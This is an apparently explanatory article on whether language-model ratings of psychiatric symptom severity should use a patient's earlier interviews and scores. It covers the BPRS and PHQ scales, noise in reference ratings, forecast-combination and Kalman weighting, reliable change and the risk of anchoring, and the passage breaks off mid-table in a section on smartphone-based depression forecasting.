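# Patient history in language-model severity ratings: earlier interviews and scores as context, and the risk of carrying scores forward

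## Severity scales, reference ratings and what a prompt can contain

A severity rating is a number on a clinical scale showing how strong a patient's symptoms are at one visit. Clinicians and researchers compare ratings over time to see whether a patient is getting better or worse. Routine care rarely produces these ratings. Fewer than 20 percent of mental health providers build regular measurement into their practice, according to *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026). Large language models can propose a rating from an interview transcript or a doctor's note. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, can also include material from the patient's earlier visits.

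Suppose a clinic interviews a young man in March and again in September. In March a trained rater gives him 50 points on a scale from 24 to 168, and in September a model rates him from the transcript of the new interview. Including the March score in the prompt would show the model how a human judged the same person, and many people who were ill six months ago are still ill. But he may have recovered, and the old score may pull the new rating towards itself more than its information justifies, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

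### Scales and questionnaires

The scale in this example is the 24-item Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), which a rater fills in after an interview. Each item covers one symptom, such as anxiety or hallucinations, and runs from 1 (absent) to 7 (extremely severe). The manual for this version, *Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)* (Ventura, Lukoff and colleagues, 1993), describes what each level from 2 to 7 looks like. These descriptions are called "anchor points", a term unrelated to anchoring. On the depression item, a patient who often feels sad but can readily turn to other things gets a 3, and one whose depression disrupts most areas of life gets a 7. Raters score the first 14 items mainly from what the patient reports and the last ten mainly from their own observations.

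In the manual, Ventura and colleagues tell raters to use every available source, including case records, so a human who follows their advice also knows about the patient's past. The score must still describe the chosen rating period, typically between a day and a month. A patient who was once sure that co-workers were drugging his coffee, and who now attributes that belief to illness, gets a 1 for unusual thought content. If he no longer worries about the drugging but is still convinced that it happened, he gets a 3 or 4.

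The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire that people complete themselves, without a rater. They report how often each of eight depressive symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 24. It omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. The usual cutoff for probable depression is 10. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) compared that cutoff with a diagnostic algorithm in a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023*, compared the cutoff with diagnostic interviews and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86 each, meaning that it catches about 86 of every 100 people with major depression and wrongly flags about 14 of every 100 without it. *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li,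 He and Wu, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic counselling conversations, counts a change of five points or more as large, because clinicians regard five points as the smallest meaningful change in treatment monitoring.

### Why the reference rating is noisy

To judge a model's rating, researchers compare it with a reference rating, a score from a human rater or a questionnaire. Trained people who assess the same patient often choose different scores, so the reference shouldn't be treated as the truth, although many papers call it "ground truth".

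Li, Zirikly and colleagues measured how closely psychiatrists agreed when rating severity from 77 real psychiatric notes. After practising together on 70 other notes, three board-certified psychiatrists scored each note on the Clinical Global Impression severity scale, a single rating from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Their agreement was good by the standards of the field. Each pair had a weighted kappa of 0.77 or 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and small disagreements lower the value less than large ones. But all three gave the same score to only 22 of the 77 notes.

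For the BPRS, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from disagreement between raters. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) cites a 1993 study that found an ICC of 0.70. Training improves agreement. In *Reliability of an Italian standardized and expanded Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale* (1999), medical students, psychiatrists and psychologists all reached high agreement after a video course. Raters in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme (AMP-SCZ), a large international study of young people at risk of psychosis, first had to pass a reliability test, and *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports ICCs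 above 0.8 between trainees and an expert standard. Figures from training material can overstate reliability, though. The programme's own psychosis interview, the PSYCHS, has an ICC of 0.97, but that figure comes from written practice cases. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside values of 0.79 to 0.88 for two older interviews of the same kind.

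Questionnaire scores also contain error. *Charting the course of depression care* pooled eight studies in which 1,208 people filled in the PHQ-9 twice, and found a test–retest reliability of 0.82, with wide differences between the studies. Some of the shortfall from 1 may be real change between the two sittings. If the whole shortfall is error, and scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, the error has a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.82), or about 2.1 points. Even a model that predicted everyone's true level exactly would then typically miss the questionnaire score by about two points. A person whose true level is 9 would score at or above the cutoff of 10 about a third of the time.

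A reference rating can also draw on information that no transcript contains. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models on 541 real interviews with psychiatric inpatients and found that "apparent sadness", which clinicians judge largely from the patient's face and posture, was among the hardest symptoms to score.

### From transcript to number

A language model's severity rating is a number in the text it generates, based only on its training and the prompt. Zhu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of 15 symptoms. Each prompt contained a definition of the symptom and its scoring rules, descriptions of absent, low, moderate and high levels, an instruction to rely only on explicit evidence, and the relevant part of the transcript. The model had to return a severity and a frequency from 0 to 6, with a summary of three to five sentences justifying them.

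The scale's manual belongs in the prompt because models cannot reliably reproduce its contents. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini could not dependably list the 24 BPRS items, so they pasted in the full instructions. Kebe and colleagues tested the effect of such guidance on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale for depression, which has ten items scored from 0 to 6. Without guidance, the standard version of Qwen 3 Next differed from the human score by an average of 1.15 points per item. Including definitions and level descriptions reduced this to 0.94. Asking for one item at a time and adding up the scores also helped, lowering Qwen 2.5 72B's average error on the 60-point total from 5.53 to 3.80.

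A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the current case but no scored examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, a case paired with its score, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Li, Zirikly and colleagues built a few-shot prompt from six notes in their practice set, one for each score from 1 to 6. The three psychiatrists had agreed on all six notes.

Those six notes are examples from other patients. They illustrate what scores such as 3 and 5 look like but contain nothing about the person the model is rating. A same-patient example, such as the young man's March interview with its score of 50, is also a transcript with a number attached, but it contains information about his usual level, the way he talks about his symptoms, and perhaps the habits of the rater who sees him. Papers use "few-shot" for both kinds of example, but if one kind improves ratings, that is no evidence that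 the other will. Comparison with other patients can bias even human raters. Ventura and colleagues warn raters against using patients they have interviewed before, especially severe cases, as their standard, because this lowers their scores. They recommend using healthy people living in the community instead.

### Kinds of history

The prompt for September could include the March transcript without its score, which gives the model the young man's earlier words but no human judgement of them. Li, He and Wu do this in their synthetic benchmark, where a method may read earlier sessions but never gets an earlier score. The prompt could instead include the March score of 50 alone, which is short and gives his former level but not the symptoms behind it. It could also include both the transcript and the score, which shows which statements went with which rating. Chen and colleagues compared these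 three options in patients at risk of schizophrenia.

A summary of the March visit is shorter than a transcript, but the person or machine that wrote it has already decided what matters. Finally, the March score of 50 may itself have come from a model. If so, any mistake the model made in March is presented in the September prompt as a fact about the patient.

A prompt can contain patient history that no one deliberately added, because doctors often copy text from an earlier note into the new one. In half of the notes that Li, Zirikly and colleagues tested, at least 81 percent of the text was copied. Even a "zero-shot" prompt with such a note includes history. In their practice round, the researchers noticed phrases such as "depressed for several weeks but now improving", so they changed the prompt to tell the model to prioritize the current presentation. With the new prompt, agreement with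 the psychiatrists was 0.81 for notes with much copied text and 0.86 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. They did not report a comparison with the old wording, so it is unclear how much the new instruction helped.

### Measuring error

Two averages describe how far predictions lie from the reference. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the root, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Either figure needs something to beat. The obvious opponent is the carry-forward baseline, which repeats the patient's last score without reading the current interview. Here are four invented patients with BPRS totals, the young man first:

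| Patient | Last visit (carry-forward) | This visit (reference) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 38 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| 4 | 44 | 45 | 41 |

The model misses by 6, 3, 3 and 4 points, which gives an MAE of 4.0 and an RMSE of 4.2. Carrying the last score forward misses by 12, 2, 0 and 1 points, which gives an MAE of 3.75 and an RMSE of 6.1. Carrying the last score forward has the lower MAE, although it uses no information from September and is badly wrong about the one patient who changed. A low average error is easy to get this way when most patients are stable.

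The ICC, which researchers also use to compare a model with a human rater, measures how well the two sets of scores agree relative to how much patients differ from one another. Its absolute-agreement version also penalises a constant shift. A model that gave each of these four patients exactly 5 points too many would have an ordinary correlation of 1 with the reference, but an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.61. Different versions of the ICC are not interchangeable. Zhu and colleagues use the absolute-agreement version for single ratings, whereas Chen and colleagues use a version for averaged ratings that ignores constant shifts. With two raters, averaging raises a single-rating value of 0.60 to 0.75.

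### How well models rate a single visit

The better models come fairly close to human raters on real interviews from AMP-SCZ. Zhu and colleagues ran 11 open-weight models on 4,691 transcript segments from 373 people. The ICC with the researchers' severity scores was 0.77 for Qwen3-Next-80B, 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.18 for the smallest model. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Agreement varied widely between symptoms. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ICC was 0.86 for hearing things that are not there and 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, the unfounded belief that someone is in love with you.

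Models also tended to score too high where the researcher had given less than 4 out of 6. Llama-3.3-70B's scores correctly identified 93 percent of the visits that met the criteria for high risk, but only 58 percent of those that did not. Two experts reviewed the 15 segments with the largest disagreements and found that in about half, the models had treated an understandable experience, such as mistrust after a bad experience with other people, as a symptom. In two segments, the experts thought that the model's score fitted the transcript and that the researcher had probably known something that was not in it.

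GPT-4o did better still on the 77 depression notes from Li, Zirikly and colleagues, reaching a zero-shot kappa of 0.85 with the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. Adding the six scored examples did not improve on this. The kappa was higher than that between any two of the psychiatrists, but this does not make the model the better rater, because averaging three people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. The model again scored too high more often than too low, with 22 notes above the psychiatrists' average and 9 below, though only one was off by two points or more. Kappa was 0.72 for notes below the median length and 0.92 for the others.

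Stronger models are now available, and Zhu and colleagues used only open-weight ones, partly to avoid sending sensitive interviews to outside companies. AMP-SCZ interviewed participants at up to eight points over two years, but the models scored each visit without any information from earlier ones.

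## How much weight an earlier score deserves

In September the clinic has two pieces of evidence about the young man: an out-of-date score of 50, which a trained rater gave him in March, and a model's error-prone reading of the new interview. Forecasters who have two imperfect forecasts of the same quantity usually average them, giving the better one more weight. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers this way and showed that the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Their method also gives the weight that an earlier score deserves, and so a standard for judging whether a model relies on it too much.

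### The weight that minimises error

Let w be the weight on the earlier score:

new rating = w × earlier score + (1 − w) × current reading

The current reading is the rating that the model would give from the September interview alone. Assume that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average across patients. Let P be the mean squared error of the earlier score when it stands in for today's severity, and Z the mean squared error of the current reading. C is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when both tend to miss in the same direction. The error of the new rating is w times the first error plus (1 − w) times the second, so its average square is

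w²P + (1 − w)²Z + 2w(1 − w)C

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero: 2wP − 2(1 − w)Z + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0. Solving for w gives

w = (Z − C) / (P + Z − 2C)

and putting that value back into the curve gives the smallest possible mean squared error, (PZ − C²) / (P + Z − 2C). This is never larger than the smaller of P and Z, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out. With the right weight, then, an earlier score cannot make ratings worse on average.

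C is not zero, because researchers check both numbers against the same noisy reference rating. Suppose the young man's true level in September is 42, but the September rater gives him 38. The March score of 50 now looks 12 points too high instead of 8, and a model's reading of 45 looks 7 points too high instead of 3. The rater's mistake adds four points to both errors. If nothing else links the errors, C equals the variance of the rater's mistakes, and subtracting it from P and Z gives the mean squared errors against the patients' true levels.

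A rater's habits can raise w. If the same generous rater scores a patient in both March and September, the generosity cancels out when researchers compare the two scores, so P and C both fall and w rises. The March score is then a better guide to what this rater will write down, but no better as a guide to how ill the patient is.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues found a carry-forward RMSE of 7.19 BPRS points in real patients at risk of schizophrenia, so P is about 51.7. The other two inputs are assumptions. Zero-shot ratings did worse than 7.19 in the same patients, so the example assumes an RMSE of 8 for the current reading, or Z = 64. It also assumes that the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, or C = 16. That would fit the ICC of 0.70 from the 1993 study if patients' totals had a standard deviation of about 7.3.

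w = (64 − 16) / (51.7 + 64 − 32) = 48 / 83.7 ≈ 0.57

The smallest mean squared error is (51.7 × 64 − 16²) / 83.7, or about 36.5, so the combined rating has an RMSE of about 6.0, lower than that of either the March score or the new reading alone. The rater's own error of 4 points accounts for part of the remaining error. Measured against true levels, the combined rating has an RMSE of about 4.5, compared with 6.0 for the March score and 6.9 for the new reading.

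The combined rating understates change when a patient improves or worsens. Suppose someone's true level falls by 10 points. On average, the earlier score still reflects the old level and the new reading reflects the new one, so the combined rating falls by only 0.43 × 10, or about 4.3 points. It misses more than half of the improvement, even though the weight is the best available by the usual measure of error.

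How much goes missing depends heavily on how well the model reads the interview. The rows below keep P at 51.7 and C at an assumed 16:

| Assumed RMSE of current reading | Best weight on earlier score | Combined RMSE | Average reported fall when the true fall is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

A weight that was right for one model is therefore too high for a more accurate successor.

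### How average error can fall while change disappears

A single weight for the earlier score is a compromise between patients who have changed and patients who have not. With the assumed numbers, true changes between visits have a standard deviation of only about 4.4 points, so most patients are close to their earlier level. Combining the March score with the interview cuts the RMSE from 8 to 5.5 for a patient whose true level has not changed. The RMSE is 7.9 for a patient whose level has moved by 10 points, almost no better than the interview alone, and 10.2 after a move of 15 points, clearly worse than ignoring the March score. If the clinic could tell in advance which patients had changed, it should give the earlier score a weight of 0.75 for stable patients and 0.29 for those who had moved by 10 points in either direction. The clinic can't tell in advance, and an average over all patients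 mostly reflects the stable majority.

Li, He and Wu give an extreme case from their synthetic counselling data, where differences between the five-session courses account for 77 percent of the variance in depression scores and changes within a course account for the rest. Repeating a client's true average score at every session gives an average error of 1.70 points, compared with 2.59 for the best method they tested, even though it never reports a change. This prediction is impossible in practice because it requires the true scores. In their experiments, methods also estimated smaller changes when their input included earlier sessions.

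Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling a noisy estimate towards another plausible value, which adds a little bias but reduces random error. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) applied it to the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat. They pulled each average about four fifths of the way towards the group's average and used the results to predict the rest of the season. This reduced the total squared error by about 71 percent and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. The estimate got worse for Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was unusually good. He started at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season, but his shrunken estimate was .290.

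Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the method could move any one player's estimate. One version of the limit put Clemente's estimate at .351. It did worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage had put his estimate at .244, but the limited version put it at .218. A limit improves the estimate when an extreme number is accurate but worsens it when the number is due to bad luck. A clinic that capped the influence of an earlier score would face the same trade-off. If the model correctly scores the young man's September interview at 38, giving the March score a weight of 0.57 raises the result to 45. Capping the change at 4 points would bring the result down to 42, but the cap would also leave in more of the error when the model misreads an interview.

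Choosing a lower weight for everyone is simpler and adds surprisingly little error. In the worked example, a weight of 0.3 raises the combined RMSE from 6.0 to 6.5, but the combined score then reflects 7.0 points of a 10-point fall instead of 4.3. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rating is for. The formula treats errors of the same size as equally bad in either direction and for every patient. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann (2004) showing that the best weights can change a great deal when errors in one direction are worse. This applies to a clinic that fears missing a relapse more than raising a false alarm.

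### Time, treatment and the Kalman filter

A score from last week deserves more weight than one from two years ago, because the patient has had less time to change. The Kalman filter, introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960), accounts for this. Engineers use it to track moving objects from noisy measurements. For a patient, it would store an estimate of current severity and the variance of that estimate's error.

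Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, divide the calculation into two steps. In the simplest case, the estimate stays where it is between visits, but its error variance grows by an amount Q, which represents how far the true level may have moved. Call the enlarged variance V. At the next visit a new reading arrives with error variance R, and the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

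K = V / (V + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The fraction K is called the gain, and the estimate from earlier scores gets weight 1 − K. The update reduces the error variance from V to (1 − K) × V, and then the cycle repeats.

The worked example fits this scheme. If the March score has an error variance of 16 and true changes over six months have a variance of 19.7 (P minus the error variances of the two human scores), V is 35.7. The reading's error variance against the true level is 64 − 16 = 48, so the weight on the March score is 48 / (35.7 + 48) = 0.57, as before. If the variance of true changes grows in proportion to time, the weight would be 0.71 after one month, 0.46 after a year and 0.34 after two years.

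A change of treatment should also lower the weight, however recent the old score is. Welch and Bishop describe engineers raising Q when a person whose head they are tracking starts to move quickly. Similarly, if a new drug doubled the typical size of true changes over six months, the weight on the March score would drop from 0.57 to 0.34. The filter can also shift the old estimate. If the drug usually lowers BPRS totals by 6 points, the September calculation should start from 44 instead of 50.

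These adjustments need values for Q and R, which clinics may not have. Researchers can estimate R by comparing readings with reference ratings, but Welch and Bishop note that Q is harder to estimate because nobody observes the true state directly. If Q and R stay constant, K soon settles at a constant value too. The method then has the same weakness as a single weight, because the estimate takes several visits to fully reflect a sudden recovery.

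A language model given "BPRS total in March: 50" has the score and its date, but neither variance. It may not give the score less weight as time passes or after a new prescription. Researchers would have to test this by changing only the date or the treatment in the prompt.

### Deciding whether a change is real

Some of the change that an earlier score suppresses is only noise, and suppressing it is useful. Clinicians therefore need a way to tell when a difference between two scores is too large to be measurement error. The usual tool is the reliable change index of Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*. It divides the difference between two scores by the standard deviation that such differences would have if the patient had not changed:

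index = (second score − first score) / (√2 × SE)

SE = s × √(1 − r)

SE is the standard error of measurement, s is the standard deviation of scores in an untreated group, and r is the test–retest reliability. The √2 appears because both scores contain error. In Jacobson and Truax's invented example, s is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so the denominator is 4.74. A patient who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16. Measurement error alone would put the index beyond ±1.96 for only about 5 percent of unchanged patients, so Jacobson and Truax count this change as reliable. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, lists three possible verdicts: improved, deteriorated and indeterminate. A change is indeterminate if it is too small to distinguish from error, so this verdict doesn't mean that the patient stayed the same.

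With the assumed rater error of 4 points, a reliable change between two human BPRS totals must exceed about 11 points. The young man's fall from 50 to 38 exceeds this threshold, with a reliable change index of 2.1. If the September rating is the combined 45 instead of 38, the index is 0.9, and a clinic applying the usual threshold would record a real improvement as indeterminate. On the PHQ-8, the error of about 2.1 points worked out earlier gives a threshold of 5.9, slightly more than the five points that Li, He and Wu count as a large change.

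The 11-point threshold is wrong for a combined rating, however, because that rating already contains the March score. If w is fixed and known, a clinic can recover the original 12-point fall by dividing the reported fall of 5.1 points by 0.43. (The 12-point fall would still not count as reliable, because a model with the assumed error needs a difference of nearly 16.) A fixed weight between 0 and 1 also never reverses the direction of a change. With a language model, neither result is guaranteed. Its weight on the earlier score does not appear in the output and may differ from patient to patient, so no one can correct for it afterwards.

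### When reliance becomes anchoring

By this standard, anchoring means giving an earlier score more weight than is justified. Movement towards an old score does not by itself show anchoring, since in the worked example a sensible rating should move more than halfway towards it. A number known to be uninformative, such as a random number in the prompt, deserves no weight, so any movement towards it is anchoring.

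Researchers can measure how much weight a model gives an earlier score by changing that score in the prompt and keeping the interview the same. If lowering it from 50 to 40 lowers the new rating by 8 points, the weight is 0.8, compared with the justified weight of 0.57 in the example. To estimate the justified weight, researchers need past patients with reference ratings. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* describe a regression they could use. For each patient, they would subtract the current reading from both the reference rating and the earlier score, then regress the first difference on the second to get a slope that estimates w, the justified weight.

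That regression assumes unbiased readings, but models do not always produce them. In free-form interviews with English-speaking patients, Chen and colleagues found that predicted BPRS totals averaged 28, while human ratings averaged 38. An earlier score can improve such ratings just by leading the model to rate higher. The teaching notes give a second version of the regression for biased forecasts, with an intercept and a separate weight for each source. Without the intercept, researchers could credit the patient's history with an improvement they could also get by adding a constant to every rating.

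The estimated weight is uncertain. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, explains that estimated "optimal" weights often do worse than a plain average because the uncertainty in the weight adds to the error of the combined forecast. With 45 patients and the assumed values above, the regression slope would have a standard error of about 0.10. Using the estimated slope as the weight would then add roughly 0.8 to the mean squared error, while using a fixed weight of one half would add only 0.45. With that standard error, a measured weight of 0.65 in a model would also not be good evidence of anchoring, because the justified weight could easily be that high.

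A more awkward problem is that earlier scores may bias the reference ratings themselves. BPRS raters can consult case records, so the person who rates the young man in September may know that he scored 50 in March. If that knowledge raises the September rating, the regression will give the March score too much weight. A model could then copy the human bias and appear to use history perfectly. Using reference raters who have not seen the earlier scores avoids this problem.

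A model can give earlier scores the right weight on average and still anchor on them in individual patients. Suppose the young man says in September that the voices stopped in May and that he has gone back to work. His interview is unusually clear, so the September reading deserves more weight than usual and the March score deserves less. A model that still gives the March score a weight of 0.57 is anchoring, even if 0.57 is right on average for the clinic's patients.

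## Adding a patient's own earlier interviews and scores

The most direct evidence on patient history comes from real interviews with people at clinical high risk of schizophrenia, whose symptoms suggest they may be developing a psychotic illness. Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to rate each patient's latest interview, with or without the previous interview and the previous human score. They first posted the results in August 2025, and *Schizophrenia Bulletin* published them a year later. o3-mini dates from January 2025, and current models probably read interviews better.

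### The cohort and the prompt

The interviews come from AMP-SCZ. Chen and colleagues started with the records of 901 patients and kept only the visits with both a human BPRS rating and a transcribed interview, which left 409 patients and 651 ratings. They had 433 transcripts of the PSYCHS, a semi-structured interview that covers set topics such as hallucinations and unusual beliefs, and 308 transcripts of open interviews, which vary widely in content and length. Neither type of interview follows the BPRS, so a transcript may contain nothing about some of the 24 BPRS items.

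The prompt contained the scale's manual, with short instructions before and after it. The manual's instructions left out that a score of 1 means "absent", so Chen and colleagues added this for every symptom. The model then received the unedited transcript, with speakers labelled, and had to return a score and an explanation for each item. It had no training on these data. In early trials, seemingly harmless changes in wording sometimes shifted the scores strongly, so the results depend on this prompt as well as on the model.

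### Ratings from the current interview alone

Chen and colleagues first tested zero-shot ratings and compared them with the 1993 study of human BPRS raters. Concordance is the share of an item's ratings that fall within one point of the human rating, and the table gives the median over the 24 items.

| Interviews | Correlation of totals | ICC | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English PSYCHS (374) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
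| English open (238) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Other languages, PSYCHS (59) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Other languages, open (70) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Human raters, 1993 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ratings from the PSYCHS are nearly as reliable as human ratings. That may be too generous, because their ICC of 0.73 is for averaged ratings and corresponds to about 0.57 for a single rating. The 1993 study did not specify whether its 0.70 was for single or averaged ratings.

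Concordance is even less informative here. It is higher for English open interviews than for the PSYCHS, although the totals from open interviews are much less accurate. This is probably because most patients had few symptoms. A typical total of 38 averages 1.6 points per item, so a rater who gave every patient a 1 on every item would be within one point whenever the human had given a 1 or a 2. The model did something similar with open interviews, since its correlation and ICC together imply that its totals varied only about 40 percent as much between patients as the human totals did.

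The model scored anxiety and depression too low and conceptual disorganization (confused or disconnected speech) too high when it rated from the PSYCHS. It underrated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations when it rated from open interviews. Chen and colleagues think patients often don't mention symptoms that nobody asks about. The model was also worse at items that clinicians rate by observation than at items that patients describe themselves. An earlier human rating could supply some of the missing information, because the rater had met the patient and scored every item.

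### Adding the earlier visit

Chen and colleagues ran the longitudinal test on 153 patients with at least two rated visits. The task was to predict the BPRS total from human raters at the latest visit. If a visit included both kinds of interview, they used the PSYCHS. They compared four prompts with the carry-forward baseline. They report exact errors for the best prompt and the baseline in the text, and show the rest in a chart.

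| Information used | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Current transcript | above 7.19 |
| Current and earlier transcripts | above 7.19 |
| Earlier score, repeated unchanged (carry-forward) | 7.19 |
| Current transcript and earlier score | between 6.32 and 7.19 |
| Current transcript, and earlier transcript with its score | 6.32 |

The best prompt was a one-shot prompt whose example came from the same patient. Its RMSE was 12 percent lower than that of carry-forward, which copies the patient's earlier score without using the new interview. Without an earlier score in the prompt, the model did worse than carry-forward.

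Among the 45 patients with three rated visits, the best prompt contained both earlier transcripts with their scores. Every prompt that combined the current transcript with at least one earlier score beat carry-forward. Adding earlier transcripts without their scores did not improve on zero-shot ratings.

### Where the improvement comes from

The model beats carry-forward only when it is given the earlier score. An earlier transcript alone gives the model more of the patient's words but doesn't correct how it rates them. If it underrates the young man's anxiety in September, it will probably underrate his anxiety in March too. Attaching the score gives the model an example of how a human rated similar statements. This may be why the earlier transcript and score together did better than the score alone.

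Some of the improvement could come from correcting the average score, which adding a constant would also do. With 651 ratings and only 433 PSYCHS transcripts, about a third of the rated visits must have had only an open interview. The model's totals from English open interviews were 10.4 points too low on average. If a third of the visits in the longitudinal test had only such an interview, that bias alone would add about 36 to the mean squared error of the zero-shot ratings, compared with a total of 51.7 for carry-forward. Chen and colleagues do not report the longitudinal results separately for the two kinds of interview.

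Beating carry-forward is also weaker evidence than it looks that the model used the new interview. A patient who scored unusually high last time will usually score somewhat lower next time, because part of a very high score is chance. Carry-forward ignores this. Suppose that scores have the same average and spread at both visits, and that r is the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction from the earlier score then has this error:

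RMSE = carry-forward RMSE × √((1 + r) / 2)

The 1993 study found a correlation of 0.62 between ratings by the same rater at different times. If r were 0.62 here, the straight-line prediction would have an RMSE of 6.47, close to the model's 6.32, without using the new interview. If r were about 0.55, it would match the model. Fitting such a line requires past data, and o3-mini had none from this cohort. But a model could get a similar effect by assuming that extreme scores tend to become less extreme. A better control would give the model the earlier transcript and score but withhold the current transcript. None of the five conditions in the table does this.

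Still, the new interview probably did contribute. Ratings from the PSYCHS alone correlate at 0.58 with the human totals, so the transcripts contain useful information about severity. The model's 6.32 is also close to the 6.0 that ideal weighting gave in the earlier worked example, although that example used assumed values.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, an RMSE from 153 patients has a standard error of about 0.4, and the gap between the model and carry-forward is 0.87. That gap would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level only if the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.6 or more. The correlation may well be that high, since neither prediction accounts for the human rater's error at the latest visit. Chen and colleagues report significant differences between the prompts with matched pairs and the zero-shot prompt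 in the group of 45, but they do not report a significance test against carry-forward, which is the stronger baseline.

The study did not test whether the model detects change within a patient. Chen and colleagues leave this question to larger datasets, and it would have been hard to answer with theirs. The error of carry-forward is the change between two visits, so the typical change, measured by its RMSE, was about 7 points. With the rater error assumed earlier, only a change of more than 11 points counts as reliable. If the changes are normally distributed around zero, about 19 of the 153 patients and five or six of the 45 changed that much.

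Chen and colleagues also did not alter the earlier score to measure how much weight the model gives it. They did not break down the results by the time between visits, so it is unclear whether the model gives an older score less weight.

### What the human raters may have remembered

If the human raters knew the earlier scores, they may have partly carried them forward when rating the latest visit, and this could change which prompt looks best.

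Suppose the young man's true level in September is 42. A rater who knows nothing about March rates him 42, but one who remembers his March score of 50 rates him 45. A model that reads only the new interview rates him 41, and a model that also has the March score rates him 45. Measured against the uninformed rater, the model without history is better, with an error of 1 point instead of 3. Measured against the rater who remembers, the model with history appears to have no error, while the model without it appears to be off by 4 points.

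Carry-over would also make carry-forward look more accurate. If raters moved every new score a fifth of the way towards the old one, every recorded change would shrink by a fifth, and a carry-forward RMSE of 9.0 would become 7.2. The published RMSE of 7.19 could therefore reflect patients who changed little or raters whose memory of the old scores influenced the new ones.

We can only infer whether this happened in AMP-SCZ, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether raters had access to earlier scores. The BPRS manual allows such access. The design paper, *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)*, describes 43 sites in 13 countries that study participants' outcomes over two years. *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* gives a planned sample of 2,040 people at high risk, or about 47 per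 site. With so few participants at each site, a rater could easily meet the same person again and remember roughly how ill they had seemed.

If the same person rated both visits, the earlier score also reflects that rater's stable habits, even if the rater doesn't remember the score. A model given the earlier score could therefore predict the next one better than a second clinician could, although Chen and colleagues write that a model cannot predict clinicians' ratings more accurately than human reliability allows.

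Chen and colleagues suggest having several raters rescore some of the transcripts to better estimate human reliability. The same exercise could test for carry-over if the new raters received the transcripts in random order, without names, dates or earlier scores. If the model's advantage from history shrank when measured against these new ratings, carry-over would be a likely cause. The test would be imperfect because the new raters would not see the patient's face or movements, though the model has the same limitation.

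### Recent and similar records as examples

Studies of smartphone data raise the same question about copying, with real people but not with patients in treatment. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 215 Dartmouth College students, whose phones recorded their sleep, movement and phone use between 2017 and 2022. The students also regularly completed the PHQ-4, a questionnaire with two questions about depression and two about anxiety, scored from 0 to 12. Feng and colleagues divided the total scores into four levels: normal (0–3), mild (4–6), moderate (7–9) and severe (10–12). Each model had to use one week of phone data to forecast the student's level at the end of the following week.

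The language models could receive past records as examples, each pairing phone data with the corresponding PHQ-4 level. One method chose the most recent record, and another chose the record most similar to the current week. Feng and colleagues do not say whether the similar records always came from the same student. They also tried statistical summaries of a student's own data at each PHQ-4 level, descriptions of a student's typical patterns written by a stronger model, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

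The table gives each method's macro-F1. For each severity level, F1 combines the share of actual cases that the model finds with the share of its forecasts that are right. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the four levels, so the rare severe level counts as much as the common normal one.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4.1 |
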